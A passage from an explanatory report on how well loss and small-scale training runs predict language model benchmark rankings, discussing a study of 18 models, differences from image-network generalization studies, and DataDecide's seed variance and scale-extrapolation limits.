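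Loss can also be a poor guide to performance across settings. Patel and colleagues ranked 18 models from six families, with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters, on difficult reasoning tests. Loss on ordinary web text correlated weakly with the test results, with an average Spearman coefficient of 0.36, even though the models differed greatly in size. Their training data and later training also differed, which probably weakened the usual link between size, loss and performance. A combination of the 80 scores, fitted on four tests and checked on the other two, reached 0.81. But the check ranked some of the same models used for fitting, so entirely new models would be a harder test.

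### What differs from the image studies

Unlike most networks in the image studies, large language models never come close to zero training loss, and they are often trained on each text only once. Their loss on new text is then usually close to their training loss, so a metric that predicts the gap between the two is of little use for choosing a model. The gap between predicting text well and doing well on the tasks people care about matters more.

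Researchers also have far fewer models to learn from than the 10,000 networks of Dziugaite and colleagues. DataDecide took about 820,000 hours on high-end processors but has only one learning rate for each model size. Its target ranking is also uncertain, because for some datasets the accuracy of the largest models on most benchmarks varied between seeds with a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points. An average over three seeds can therefore have a standard error of more than 1 point.

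Developers cannot check the ranking at the scale where they will use it, and this difference is the hardest to overcome. They cannot use a validation set to choose a dataset for a very large model, because that would require training a large model on every candidate dataset, which the small runs are meant to avoid. DataDecide shows that 150-million-parameter models predict the order at 1 billion fairly well, but the order may not hold for models a hundred times larger. Training intermediate-sized models on the two or three leading datasets would reveal some reversals in the ranking before the final run, but not those that occur only at full scale.
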